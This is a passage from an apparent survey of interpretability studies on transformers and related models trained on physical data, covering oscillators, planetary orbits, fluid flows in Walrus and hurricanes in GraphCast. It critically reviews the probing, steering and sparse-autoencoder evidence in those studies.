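3. The intermediate explains nearly all the variation in some hidden state.
4. Changing the encoded intermediate changes the output as the method predicts.

They call the first two correlational, the third weak causal evidence and the fourth strong causal evidence. Calling the third "causal" overstates it, because it involves no change to the model, and a hidden state could be devoted to w without any later layer using it.

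### Three ways to predict the next step

A mass on a spring obeys

x″ + 2γx′ + ω²x = 0

where x is the position, ω sets how fast the mass oscillates and γ is the amount of damping, or friction. With v for the velocity, the same law reads

x′ = v

v′ = −ω²x − 2γv

The right-hand sides are a matrix A, with rows (0, 1) and (−ω², −2γ), multiplied by the state (x, v). The transformer receives the position and velocity at regular intervals Δt and predicts the next pair. Its input does not include ω, γ or Δt.

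The researchers compared three standard numerical methods. A linear multistep method combines the rates of change at several recent steps, and its intermediate is AΔt. A Taylor expansion starts from the current state and adds corrections with increasing powers of AΔt. The researchers used the third power as its intermediate. The matrix exponential method multiplies the current state by the matrix e^(AΔt) and is exact for a step of any length. Without friction, this matrix has the rows (cos ωΔt, (sin ωΔt)/ω) and (−ω sin ωΔt, cos ωΔt).

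If a frictionless oscillator with ω = 1 starts at rest at x = 1, a first-order Taylor step of Δt = 0.5 leaves its position at 1, because the velocity is 0. The acceleration is −1, so the velocity becomes −0.5. The exact values are cos 0.5 = 0.878 for the position and −sin 0.5 = −0.479 for the velocity.

| Method | Position and velocity after Δt = 0.5 | After Δt = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor, first order | 1, −0.5 | 1, −3 |
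| Taylor, third order | 0.875, −0.479 | −3.5, 1.5 |
| A two-step multistep method | 0.880, −0.531 | 0.788, −5.985 |
| Matrix exponential (exact) | 0.878, −0.479 | −0.990, −0.141 |

The approximations are reasonably accurate for short time steps but fail for long ones. Δt in the training data ranged from zero to one full period (6.28 for ω = 1), so a model that relied on either approximation would make large errors on many sequences.

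### The matrix exponential wins, without friction

The researchers again trained 25 small transformers. In each cell of the table, the first number is for motion without friction and the second for underdamped motion, where there is friction but the mass still oscillates.

| Criterion | Multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Best encoding of the intermediate | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.54 |
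| 2. Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
| 3. Variation explained by the intermediate | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
| 4. Share of models that beat guessing after the intervention | 0.44 / – | 0.44 / – | 0.72 / – |

For the fourth criterion, they replaced a hidden state with the reverse probe's reconstruction of it. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 models still predicted the motion better than guessing, and errors were about ten times smaller than with the other methods. They also computed the matrix for a different Δt or ω and inserted the corresponding hidden state. The matrix exponential was again the best at making the models predict as if the spring or the time step had changed.

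The moderate scores of the other two methods are probably by-products. The matrix exponential is the sum

e^(AΔt) = 1 + AΔt + (AΔt)²/2 + (AΔt)³/6 + …

so a hidden state that encodes it will also correlate with AΔt and (AΔt)³. When the researchers built artificial hidden states from the matrix exponential alone, the other two methods got nearly the same scores on criteria 1 and 3 as they had in the real models. Few studies of language models include a check this direct on rival explanations.

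The result doesn't show that the model has a concept of a spring. The matrix e^(AΔt) takes each state to the next, and a model can estimate it from a few consecutive states without that concept, as Qwen3 may have done in its forecasts. The interventions can't rule this out, since they changed ω and Δt by changing the matrix.

With friction, every score drops, and all three intermediates together explain less than a quarter of the variation in the hidden states. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest several reasons. They used shorter time steps for the damped data, so the model may have been able to rely on an approximate method that wasn't on their list. Friction also brings the mass to rest, which makes crude predictions good enough, and it adds more distinct numbers to the matrix.

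One experiment suggests that the models learned something general. A transformer trained only on underdamped motion could also predict overdamped motion, where friction is so strong that the mass returns to rest without oscillating. The textbook solution contains sines and cosines for underdamped motion but only exponentials for overdamped motion, so a model that had fitted the first formula should fail on the second. The models were simpler than most transformers, with one attention head and no rescaling step, and the data had no noise.

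### Encoding a frequency without responding to it

Larger forecasting models often encode a quantity much better than they use it. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that other researchers had trained on large collections of time series. They simulated pairs of series with identical noise that differed in one parameter, such as the slope of a trend or the frequency of an oscillation. They then compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in a reference forecast based on the underlying law.

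In 42 of 63 combinations of model and parameter, linear probes recovered the parameter at least 95 percent as well as a reference estimate that was also given the law. But when the input changed, the median change in the forecast was only 46 percent of what it should have been, and three models responded to a change of slope in the wrong direction. Editing the hidden state directly could produce the right forecast, so the later layers weren't the obstacle. Changing the input usually moved the hidden state in a different direction from the edits that worked.

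In a simpler setting, the link between encoding a parameter and using it can be almost perfect. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) studies transformers trained on systems such as the logistic map, in which each value is rx(1 − x), where x is the previous value and r is fixed. It reports that replacing the second layer's attention output with the output from a run with a different r transferred more than 99.999 percent of the effect on the prediction. The same patch in the first layer transferred 0.015 percent, and a random patch of equal size moved the prediction further from the intended one. However, the model received r as an input, whereas the oscillator models had to infer their parameters from the motion.

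### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to cannonballs and tides:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law of gravitation or only patterns in the shape and timing of orbits, like those Kepler described. Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

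A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. The training data contained about 20 billion tokens and gave the planets' positions every week or every six months. Each coordinate was assigned to one of 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (the distance from the Earth to the sun is one unit), and each bin was a token. On new solar systems, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the squared error from guessing that the planet stays where it is.

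The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using the true forces at 1 percent of the points. The predicted forces were poor. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula, to find the law behind its answers. They did this for five samples, which they called galaxies, and got five different laws, all wrong. One was

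F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't even contain the distance. As a control, they fitted a simple method to the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted the forces well, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its answers in all five galaxies.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample, but their appendix suggests a more mundane explanation. The five galaxies were random draws of 1,000 points from the same test set, and one fine-tuned model made all the predictions. If those predictions follow no short formula, the search for a formula will fit different chance patterns in each draw. The control shows that the search works when there is a law to find, so the experiment is good evidence that the model's forces don't obey Newton's law. It is only weak evidence that the model uses a different law for each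 galaxy.

The control had the masses and the transformer didn't, but this difference doesn't seem to explain the transformer's failure. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so nobody could work it out from the positions. However, the experiment on our own solar system removed the masses by rescaling the forces in each orbit, and the model still failed. For the simulated systems, the researchers included two true forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. If the force is 9 units at a distance of 2 AU, Newton's law makes it 4 units at 3 AU whatever the masses are. A new model trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move, did no better.

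### The inductive bias probe

Predicting forces is only one task, so Vafa and colleagues wanted a more general test of whether a model has a world model, meaning an internal representation of the states and rules that generate its data. Their inductive bias probe fine-tunes the model on many small, artificial tasks and examines its predictions for inputs whose answers it hasn't seen, rather than its hidden states. Because a few examples never determine the remaining answers, these predictions reveal which inputs the model treats as alike.

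The researchers' simplest world is a line of five positions. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) compares it to a row of lily pads, where a frog calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. Starting from the first pad, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second pad. The researchers give each pad a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences, and repeat this with 100 sets of labels. A model that tracks the frog's position should always give the same label to two sequences that end on the same pad, and should give different labels about half the time to two that end on different pads.

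This gives two scores:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model's score. Both are needed because a model that always outputs 1 gets a perfect R-IB. The table compares transformers trained to predict the next move with transformers fine-tuned from random weights.

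| Transformer | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| Five lily pads, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Five lily pads, random weights | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Othello, trained | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Othello, random weights | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The trained model's predicted moves were legal every time for the lily pads and 99.9 percent of the time for Othello. Yet learning to play Othello didn't help at all by these scores.

For orbits, the artificial tasks were random linear combinations of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that determine the motion. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

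For Othello, the same researchers also fine-tuned the models on three other questions about the board. The trained transformer correctly identified which colour had more pieces 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one that started from random weights. It must therefore have learned something about the board before fine-tuning that the two scores do not measure.

### Boards with the same legal moves

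If the Othello models don't group games by board, they may group them by the set of legal next moves, as Vafa and colleagues suspected. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and predicting a legal move requires only that set.

To test this, they split the D-IB score. For pairs of different boards with different legal moves, the transformer scored 0.63. For pairs with the same legal moves, it scored 0.46, so it was more likely to treat those boards as alike. The other four types of network they tested showed the same pattern. They also fine-tuned Mamba models, which have a different architecture, to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructions often contained mistakes but still allowed the same moves as the real board.

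This is consistent with the success of linear probes on OthelloGPT, because a model can encode the full board and still rely on which moves are legal when it learns a new task from 100 examples.

### A small test of language models in 2025

Vafa and colleagues also tested the language models o3 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google). Each prompt contained 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten numbers were forces. The models had to predict the numbers for the remaining positions, and most of their answers were poor.

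The test covered only five solar systems and involved no fine-tuning. It measured whether the models recognised an inverse-square law in unlabelled numbers, not whether they knew Newton's law. It was done in 2025, so it isn't evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Coordinates as unrelated tokens

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the orbit model failed for specific, fixable reasons. One is the way it represents positions. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with a random vector, so neighbouring bins are initially no more related than distant ones, and the model has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

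The released model learned the coordinates only roughly. A linear probe recovered them from the token embeddings with an R² of about 0.86. For coordinates spread evenly between −50 and 50 AU, that means a typical error of about 11 AU, more than the distance from the sun to Saturn. Points on a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds. Liu and colleagues call this a deal breaker because, without the distance, a model can't compute a force that depends on it.

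That conclusion is too strong. The same model predicts positions far more precisely than 11 AU, so it must encode the precise information either nonlinearly or in later layers. The poor map may make forces harder to learn, but not impossible to compute.

To find out when a good map forms, the researchers trained small transformers on sine waves and varied the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V. The map's error followed

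1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by 2.2. To keep the error constant, the data must therefore grow faster than the number of bins. Larger embeddings helped only up to about eight dimensions.

This law can't explain the 0.86 by itself. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts an error of about one in ten million, but the actual error was 0.14. The formula comes from experiments with at most 1,024 bins and about 100,000 tokens. The researchers also found that the gains slow markedly with more data. Using fewer bins still helped a great deal at larger scales.

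### Training with noisy positions

The alternative to tokens is to give the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which makes a learned map unnecessary. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to errors that build up when a model predicts many steps ahead. Each prediction becomes part of the next input, and small errors soon sent the predicted planet into the sun or out of the solar system. Tokens limit this buildup because every prediction has to be one of the bins.

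Their solution was to add random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct answer exact:

loss = Σ ‖r_next − f(r_now + σε, r_before + σε′, …)‖²

Here r is a position, f is the model, the ε terms are random and σ sets the amount of noise. The model learns to make good predictions from slightly wrong positions, such as its own earlier predictions. With a moderate σ of about 0.1, the generated orbits became much more accurate. With the best settings for each approach, plain numbers worked better than tokens at every amount of data tested. Without the noise, tokens could work better when there was a lot of data, which may be why the original study preferred them.

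### Ellipses from long windows, forces from short ones

Even with these changes, the transformer didn't become Newtonian. The remaining factor was its context length, the number of past positions it could see. In Newton's physics, two recent positions and the force are enough to predict the next position, provided the time step is short:

r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_before + aΔt²

The acceleration a is −GM r/|r|³, where M is the sun's mass and r is the planet's position relative to the sun. Take a circular orbit of radius 1 with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2. If the planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity adds aΔt² = (−0.04, 0), which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimals. A model that sees 100 positions could instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as Kepler did.

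Liu and colleagues probed the hidden states for both sets of quantities. The ellipse is described by its long and short axes and a vector pointing towards the planet's closest approach to the sun.

| Context length | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 positions | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

Between these extremes, longer windows gradually made the ellipse easier to read and the force harder to read. They also improved predictions many steps ahead, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors than a force computed from two.

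The near-perfect score for force is weaker evidence than it looks. Rearranging the formula above gives

a ≈ (r_next − 2r_now + r_before) / Δt²

Each component of the acceleration is thus a weighted sum of the two inputs and the correct output. A linear probe can recover both components from any hidden state that holds the inputs and an accurate prediction, even if the model made that prediction by a method unrelated to gravity. The strength of the force isn't such a weighted sum, so recovering it is better evidence. But the researchers made no interventions, so the Newtonian model meets only the first of the four criteria used for the oscillator.

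### How much the reply settles

The reply agrees that the original model didn't learn Newton's mechanics, and its own improved models didn't either until the researchers cut the context window to two positions. That change gave the models a strong hint, since it built in the fact that Newton's law depends only on the recent past. The simulations were also easier because each had a single planet and the same central mass, so the force depended only on position.

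It does refute the idea that an ordinary transformer trained to predict orbits can't encode forces, but that claim does not appear in the original study. In MIT's article, Vafa says the question was not whether such models could make the leap to a world model but "have they done it so far?"

The two studies also measured different things. Liu and colleagues read forces from hidden states, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a model does when learning a new task. Running the inductive bias probe on the two-position model would be the obvious way to connect them, but nobody has reported doing so. If that model computes with forces, it should learn to predict them from a few examples.

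Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) later came closer to this in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* by keeping the tokens and changing the training. They trained transformers on two-body orbits and had some versions also predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, this reduced the average squared error of long forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 AU². Part of the gain may have come from extra information, since angular momentum depends on masses and velocities that the ordinary model never saw. When both versions received these as inputs, the error was 0.23 AU² without the angular momentum task and 0.14 with it, and the version with the task did better in only three of five comparisons.

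They also fine-tuned their models on a few force labels per orbit. The best version used positions relative to the star and an additional training objective about how hidden states change over time. It raised the average cosine between predicted and true force directions from 0.34 to 0.54, where 1 would be perfect. A cosine of 0.54 corresponds to an angle of 57 degrees, so the predicted directions were still far off, and the result comes from a single pretraining run. Adding a component that compares pairs of bodies cut the forecast error by about two thirds, but the predicted orbits then conserved angular momentum less well.

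### Which lessons could apply to text

The orbit model's failure to discover Newton's law is weak evidence about language models, whose training text states the law many times. That text also describes forces, masses and accelerations by name, whereas the orbit model was trained only on positions. Conversely, a language model's ability to state the law doesn't show that it would find the law in data.

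The problem with coordinate tokens is more likely to carry over to language models. They also start with unrelated vectors for different numbers, and if a number rarely appears in text, they have few chances to learn how it relates to other numbers. Training overcomes this for common numbers, since GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B encode whole numbers in an orderly helix, but that doesn't show whether it does so for rarer ones.

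The effect of context length suggests a way to improve the energy experiments with Qwen3, where the model may also have been continuing a pattern. Researchers could probe for both the physical quantities and the coefficients of the pattern, then change each in turn to see which ones the forecast depends on.

The inductive bias probe could also be applied to technical concepts learned from text. For the periodic table, researchers could give each group a random label, fine-tune a model on a few elements from each group, and test it on the rest. If the model treats each group as a unit, it should give potassium the same label as sodium. Fixed word embeddings would be the obvious baseline.

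## Fluid flow and weather in models trained on simulated fields

A few numbers can describe a planet's motion, but a fluid has a velocity and a pressure at every point. The concepts physicists use for fluids, such as vortices and shock waves, are patterns across many of these points, and the data contains no labels for them. A transformer could still learn to encode them if they help it predict the flow.

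### How Walrus processes a flow

Walrus is a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer from the research group Polymathic AI. Its training data cover nineteen physical scenarios, from astrophysics to acoustics, and come mostly from The Well, a 15-terabyte collection of simulations. Walrus takes several consecutive snapshots of a system and predicts how the last one will change by the next time step. To simulate a longer period, researchers feed its predictions back in.

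The main example is shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other and the boundaries between them can roll up into vortices. Each snapshot is a grid of 256 × 512 points with four numbers per point: two velocity components, pressure and the concentration of a dye-like tracer. Walrus's encoder compresses the grid into 32 × 32 tokens, so each token represents about 8 × 16 points, or 512 numbers. Walrus computes a new vector for every patch, whereas text tokens and the orbit model's coordinate bins come from fixed vocabularies.

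The tokens then pass through 40 blocks. Each block has one attention layer that combines information from different places and another that combines it from the current and earlier times. A decoder turns the result back into a grid.

### Adding and removing vortices

In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single direction in Walrus's hidden states controls vortices. They ran the model on shear flows with vortices and on smooth ones, and saved the hidden states after the last block. They rescaled each entry by its usual mean and spread, then subtracted the average state of the smooth flows from the average state of the flows with vortices, separately for each place and time in the simulation. They steered new runs with the difference, Δ, at a strength set by a factor α, and scaled the hidden states back to their original length.

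Subtracting Δ from a flow with two large vortices gradually smoothed them away as α rose from 0 to 1. This alone is weak evidence, because Walrus predicts changes, and an intervention that suppressed all change would also keep an initially smooth flow smooth. Adding Δ to a smooth flow is a better test, and it produced slight rotation at low α and well-formed vortices at an α of about 0.4 to 0.5.

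The same method gave a direction for diffusion, using simulations with equal viscosity but a 50-fold difference in how fast the tracer spreads. Adding this direction blurred the boundary between the layers, and subtracting it sharpened the boundary. A direction for speed, found using the same simulations sampled at different frame rates, made a vortex form earlier or later.

Fear and colleagues also applied the shear-flow directions to other systems. Because Δ has a separate vector for each place, they first averaged it over all places and times.

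| System | Direction | When added | When subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid heated from below | Vortex | Convection starts earlier and grows larger | Less convection |
| Two gases with shock waves | Vortex | More and larger rotating regions | Fewer and smaller ones |
| Two gases with shock waves | Speed | Shock fronts move faster | Shock fronts move slower |

The vortex direction turned moving spots into spirals in a simulated chemical reaction that has no flowing fluid. The researchers suggest that Walrus has an abstract representation of rotation that isn't limited to fluids.

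### What the pictures leave open

Fear and colleagues judged all these results by looking at images. They report no numerical score for how much rotation a direction added, and no comparison with random directions of the same size. The missing comparison matters most for the chemical reaction, because it forms spirals by itself under other settings, and adding a random direction might also move it from one pattern to another.

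The averaging step is important. Without it, subtracting the vortex direction from a smooth flow swapped the high and low pressure regions instead of flattening the pressure. To see why this could happen, suppose the vortices in the original simulations usually had high pressure on the left and low pressure on the right, encoded as (1, −1), while smooth flow is (0, 0). Then Δ is (1, −1), and subtracting it from smooth flow gives (−1, 1), which is just as strong a pattern. The full direction may therefore partly encode where vortices usually appear, which averaging over places removes. In shear flow, adding the averaged direction still produced a vortex, though it was smaller, less well formed and needed a higher α. Subtracting the averaged direction no longer inverted the pressure. These results make the averaged direction better evidence for a general concept than the full one.

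The choice of layer also limits the conclusion, because only the decoder follows the last block. A direction there might do little more than make the decoder draw something that looks like a vortex. Later steps respond to the change, but the experiment doesn't show that Walrus uses vorticity to predict how a flow evolves. The researchers leave open whether the steered flow follows real physics, follows an altered but consistent physics, or has only changed in appearance. When the starting flow was far from forming vortices, creating one took a push so large that the pressure and velocity became badly distorted.

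### Looking for rotation among 22,528 features

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, studied the same model, Walrus, without choosing a concept first. They trained a sparse autoencoder on block 20, a middle layer with 2,816 activations per token. The autoencoder's dictionary had 22,528 features, of which 32 could be active at a time. Walrus predicted only one step ahead, always from six snapshots of the true simulation.

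To find features related to physics, they used enstrophy, which measures the total amount of rotation in a flow:

E = ∫ ω² dx

where ω is the vorticity, or local rate of rotation. For each feature, they added up its activation over all tokens at every time step and computed the rank correlation with enstrophy. The best feature scored 0.85. When they shuffled the enstrophy values in time, the threshold for a significant score was 0.30, and about 10 percent of all features exceeded it.

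The test is probably too easy, which would explain why so many features pass. In a two-dimensional flow like this one, with no outside force, viscosity can only reduce enstrophy. Any feature that steadily fades during the simulation would have a rank correlation of 1 with enstrophy, even if it tracked something else that fades, such as the contrast in the tracer. Shuffling doesn't control for this trend because it destroys it. Enstrophy's rate of change is a harder target, and the best feature scored 0.50 on it, barely above the threshold of 0.48.

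The researchers then mapped where the top features were active in three simulations. At an early step, the maps for two of the simulations looked very similar. In both, for example, one feature was active in the bands with a high tracer concentration and another in the bands with a low concentration. Most of this similarity had disappeared by later steps. The third simulation had the same viscosity as one of the other two, but even its own top features formed no clear pattern.

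The features that fill whole bands are unlikely to encode enstrophy, since a shear flow rotates most at the boundaries between bands. They may instead encode the tracer or the direction of flow, but the study didn't test either possibility. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also caution that the lack of stable features could come from their autoencoder or from looking at only one layer.

### Do the two studies of Walrus conflict?

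The two findings are compatible because the studies addressed different questions at different depths. Fear and colleagues chose a concept and found a direction in the activations after block 40 that changes the output. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald looked for individual features at block 20 that track a physical quantity, and didn't intervene on them. A direction for vortices could be a sum of hundreds of features, none of which tracks rotation by itself. It is also possible that Walrus encodes vortices clearly only near its output.

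The second study makes it harder to accept Fear and colleagues' conclusion that steering raises confidence that such models learn genuine physical principles. If Walrus computed with something like vorticity, one might hope to find a stable trace of it halfway through the network.

Each study's methods could fill a gap in the other. Measuring enstrophy in the steered flows would replace the visual judgement with a number. Steering at block 20 and then checking which autoencoder features make up the direction that works would test whether those features affect the model's output.

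### Hurricanes in a weather model

Research on weather models has gone further with both measurement and controls. Google DeepMind's GraphCast is a graph neural network, not a transformer, but it also updates a running vector, with 512 entries, at each of 40,962 points around the globe. Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines a physical model with observations, so they are only partly simulated.

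MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on GraphCast's middle layer and compared the features with maps of tropical cyclones. They scored each feature with F1, which combines the share of cyclone points it detects with the share of its detections that are correct. The best feature scored 0.48, about the score for detecting half the cyclone points with half the detections correct, while the best single neuron scored 0.01. A score of 0.48 is good because only about one point in 10,000 lies in a cyclone. They also trained an autoencoder on an untrained GraphCast. Its features had daily and seasonal cycles too, since these are in the data, but mostly marked fixed regions of the globe.

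They then changed the cyclone feature during forecasts of Hurricane Ida. Strengthening it gave a stronger hurricane and weakening it gave a weaker one, along roughly the same path. To find out whether the altered storms were physically possible, they checked several laws, including the balance of forces around the eye:

g × (slope of the pressure surface) = v²/r + fv

Here v is the speed of the wind around the eye, r is the distance from the eye, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and f describes the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 50 km from the eye and Ida's latitude, a wind of 40 m/s needs a slope of about 3.5 metres per kilometre, and a wind of 50 m/s needs 5.5. A model that only added faster winds, without steepening the slope to match, would break this rule. GraphCast's winds and pressures stayed in balance for moderate changes, but the largest increase produced a runaway storm.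 As the researchers note, later layers may have repaired an unphysical state, so the balance may reflect the whole model more than the feature.

*Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (Gu and Last, 2026) added the controls missing from the Walrus experiments. In forecasts of seven storms, Gu and Last reduced one feature at a time to its usual level on days without storms. The median storm's central pressure then fell by 2.5 hPa less when the feature was associated with rising, stormy air, and by 3.0 hPa less when it was associated with rotation near the surface. Doing the same to features that were active equally often but unrelated to the storm changed the drop by less than 0.1 hPa.

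Amplifying the feature for stormy air cut the median error in storm pressure by 51 percent, but only when the researchers picked the best strength for each storm in hindsight. When they chose the strength using the other storms, the median error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the unmodified forecast's 6.4 hPa. The features therefore affect how storms develop, but they aren't yet a way to improve forecasts.

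The same study also found a feature that is active at the same points of GraphCast's internal mesh whatever the weather. Removing it raised the error of a global two-day forecast by 19 percent.

Individual features also depend on the autoencoder. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast. The median F1 of the best cyclone feature ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 across the five. In all of them, information about a cyclone's position, intensity and pressure pattern was spread over several partly overlapping features. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald's search might likewise have given more consistent results for groups of features than for single ones.

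Researchers have studied transformer weather models less. Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, found that the main direction of variation in the small version of one such model, Aurora, separates winter from summer, while stormy and calm days overlap. They had only 17 stormy days, and they averaged the hidden states over the whole United States, which could easily hide a local storm.

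### Attention heads that detect collisions

Unlike these studies, *Emergence of Computational Structure in a Neural Network Physics Simulator* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) followed a concept through training, though in a much simpler system, a box of particles that fall and bounce off each other. Its model is close to a transformer, with one residual stream per particle. Attention moves information between particles, which is necessary for predicting collisions.

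For each attention head, the researchers measured the share of its attention that went to nearby particles. Across five training runs, that share ended up near 0 for many heads and near 0.95 for another large group. Heads in between detected collisions only in some situations, such as when the particles had settled. One head at first detected collisions only near the bottom of the box, but later detected them almost everywhere. As these heads developed, the correlation between attention and distance usually changed as a power of the training step, so progress kept slowing down. Heads that start developing early should therefore end up better formed than those that start late.

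A head that attends to touching particles may not be the one that calculates how they bounce. A follow-up, *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), provides some evidence that attention heads contribute to this calculation. The researchers estimated how the model's loss would change if its data contained more states with strong collision forces, allowing only the weights in the attention heads to vary. Early in training, more collisions would have raised the loss. The effect reversed just as the model's errors on colliding particles fell rapidly. The reversal did not appear when all the weights could vary.

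### Concepts without words

In the follow-up, the researchers had to identify total collision force as the quantity to track. This step is easier with text-trained models. Their training text already contains words like "vortex", the Jacobian lens can turn a hidden state into a list of words, and another language model can describe what a feature's passages have in common. Walrus has no vocabulary, so running one of its directions through the decoder would give a picture of a flow, which a person would still have to interpret. Physicists don't always agree on how to do that. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that there are competing definitions of a coherent structure in a flow, based for example on how it carries material or how predictable it is.

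In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) distinguish understanding how a model works from connecting that understanding to what scientists already know. GraphCast's mesh feature shows that we can do the first without the second, since we know where the feature is active and how much the forecast depends on it, but no meteorological term describes it.

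Simulations make it easier to check a proposed label for a feature. Researchers can compare a feature in Walrus with the rotation in the simulated flow, whereas a language model feature that is active on the word "vortex" may represent only the word. The comparison covers only the quantities someone thought to calculate, so a search limited to standard weather variables would have missed the mesh feature.
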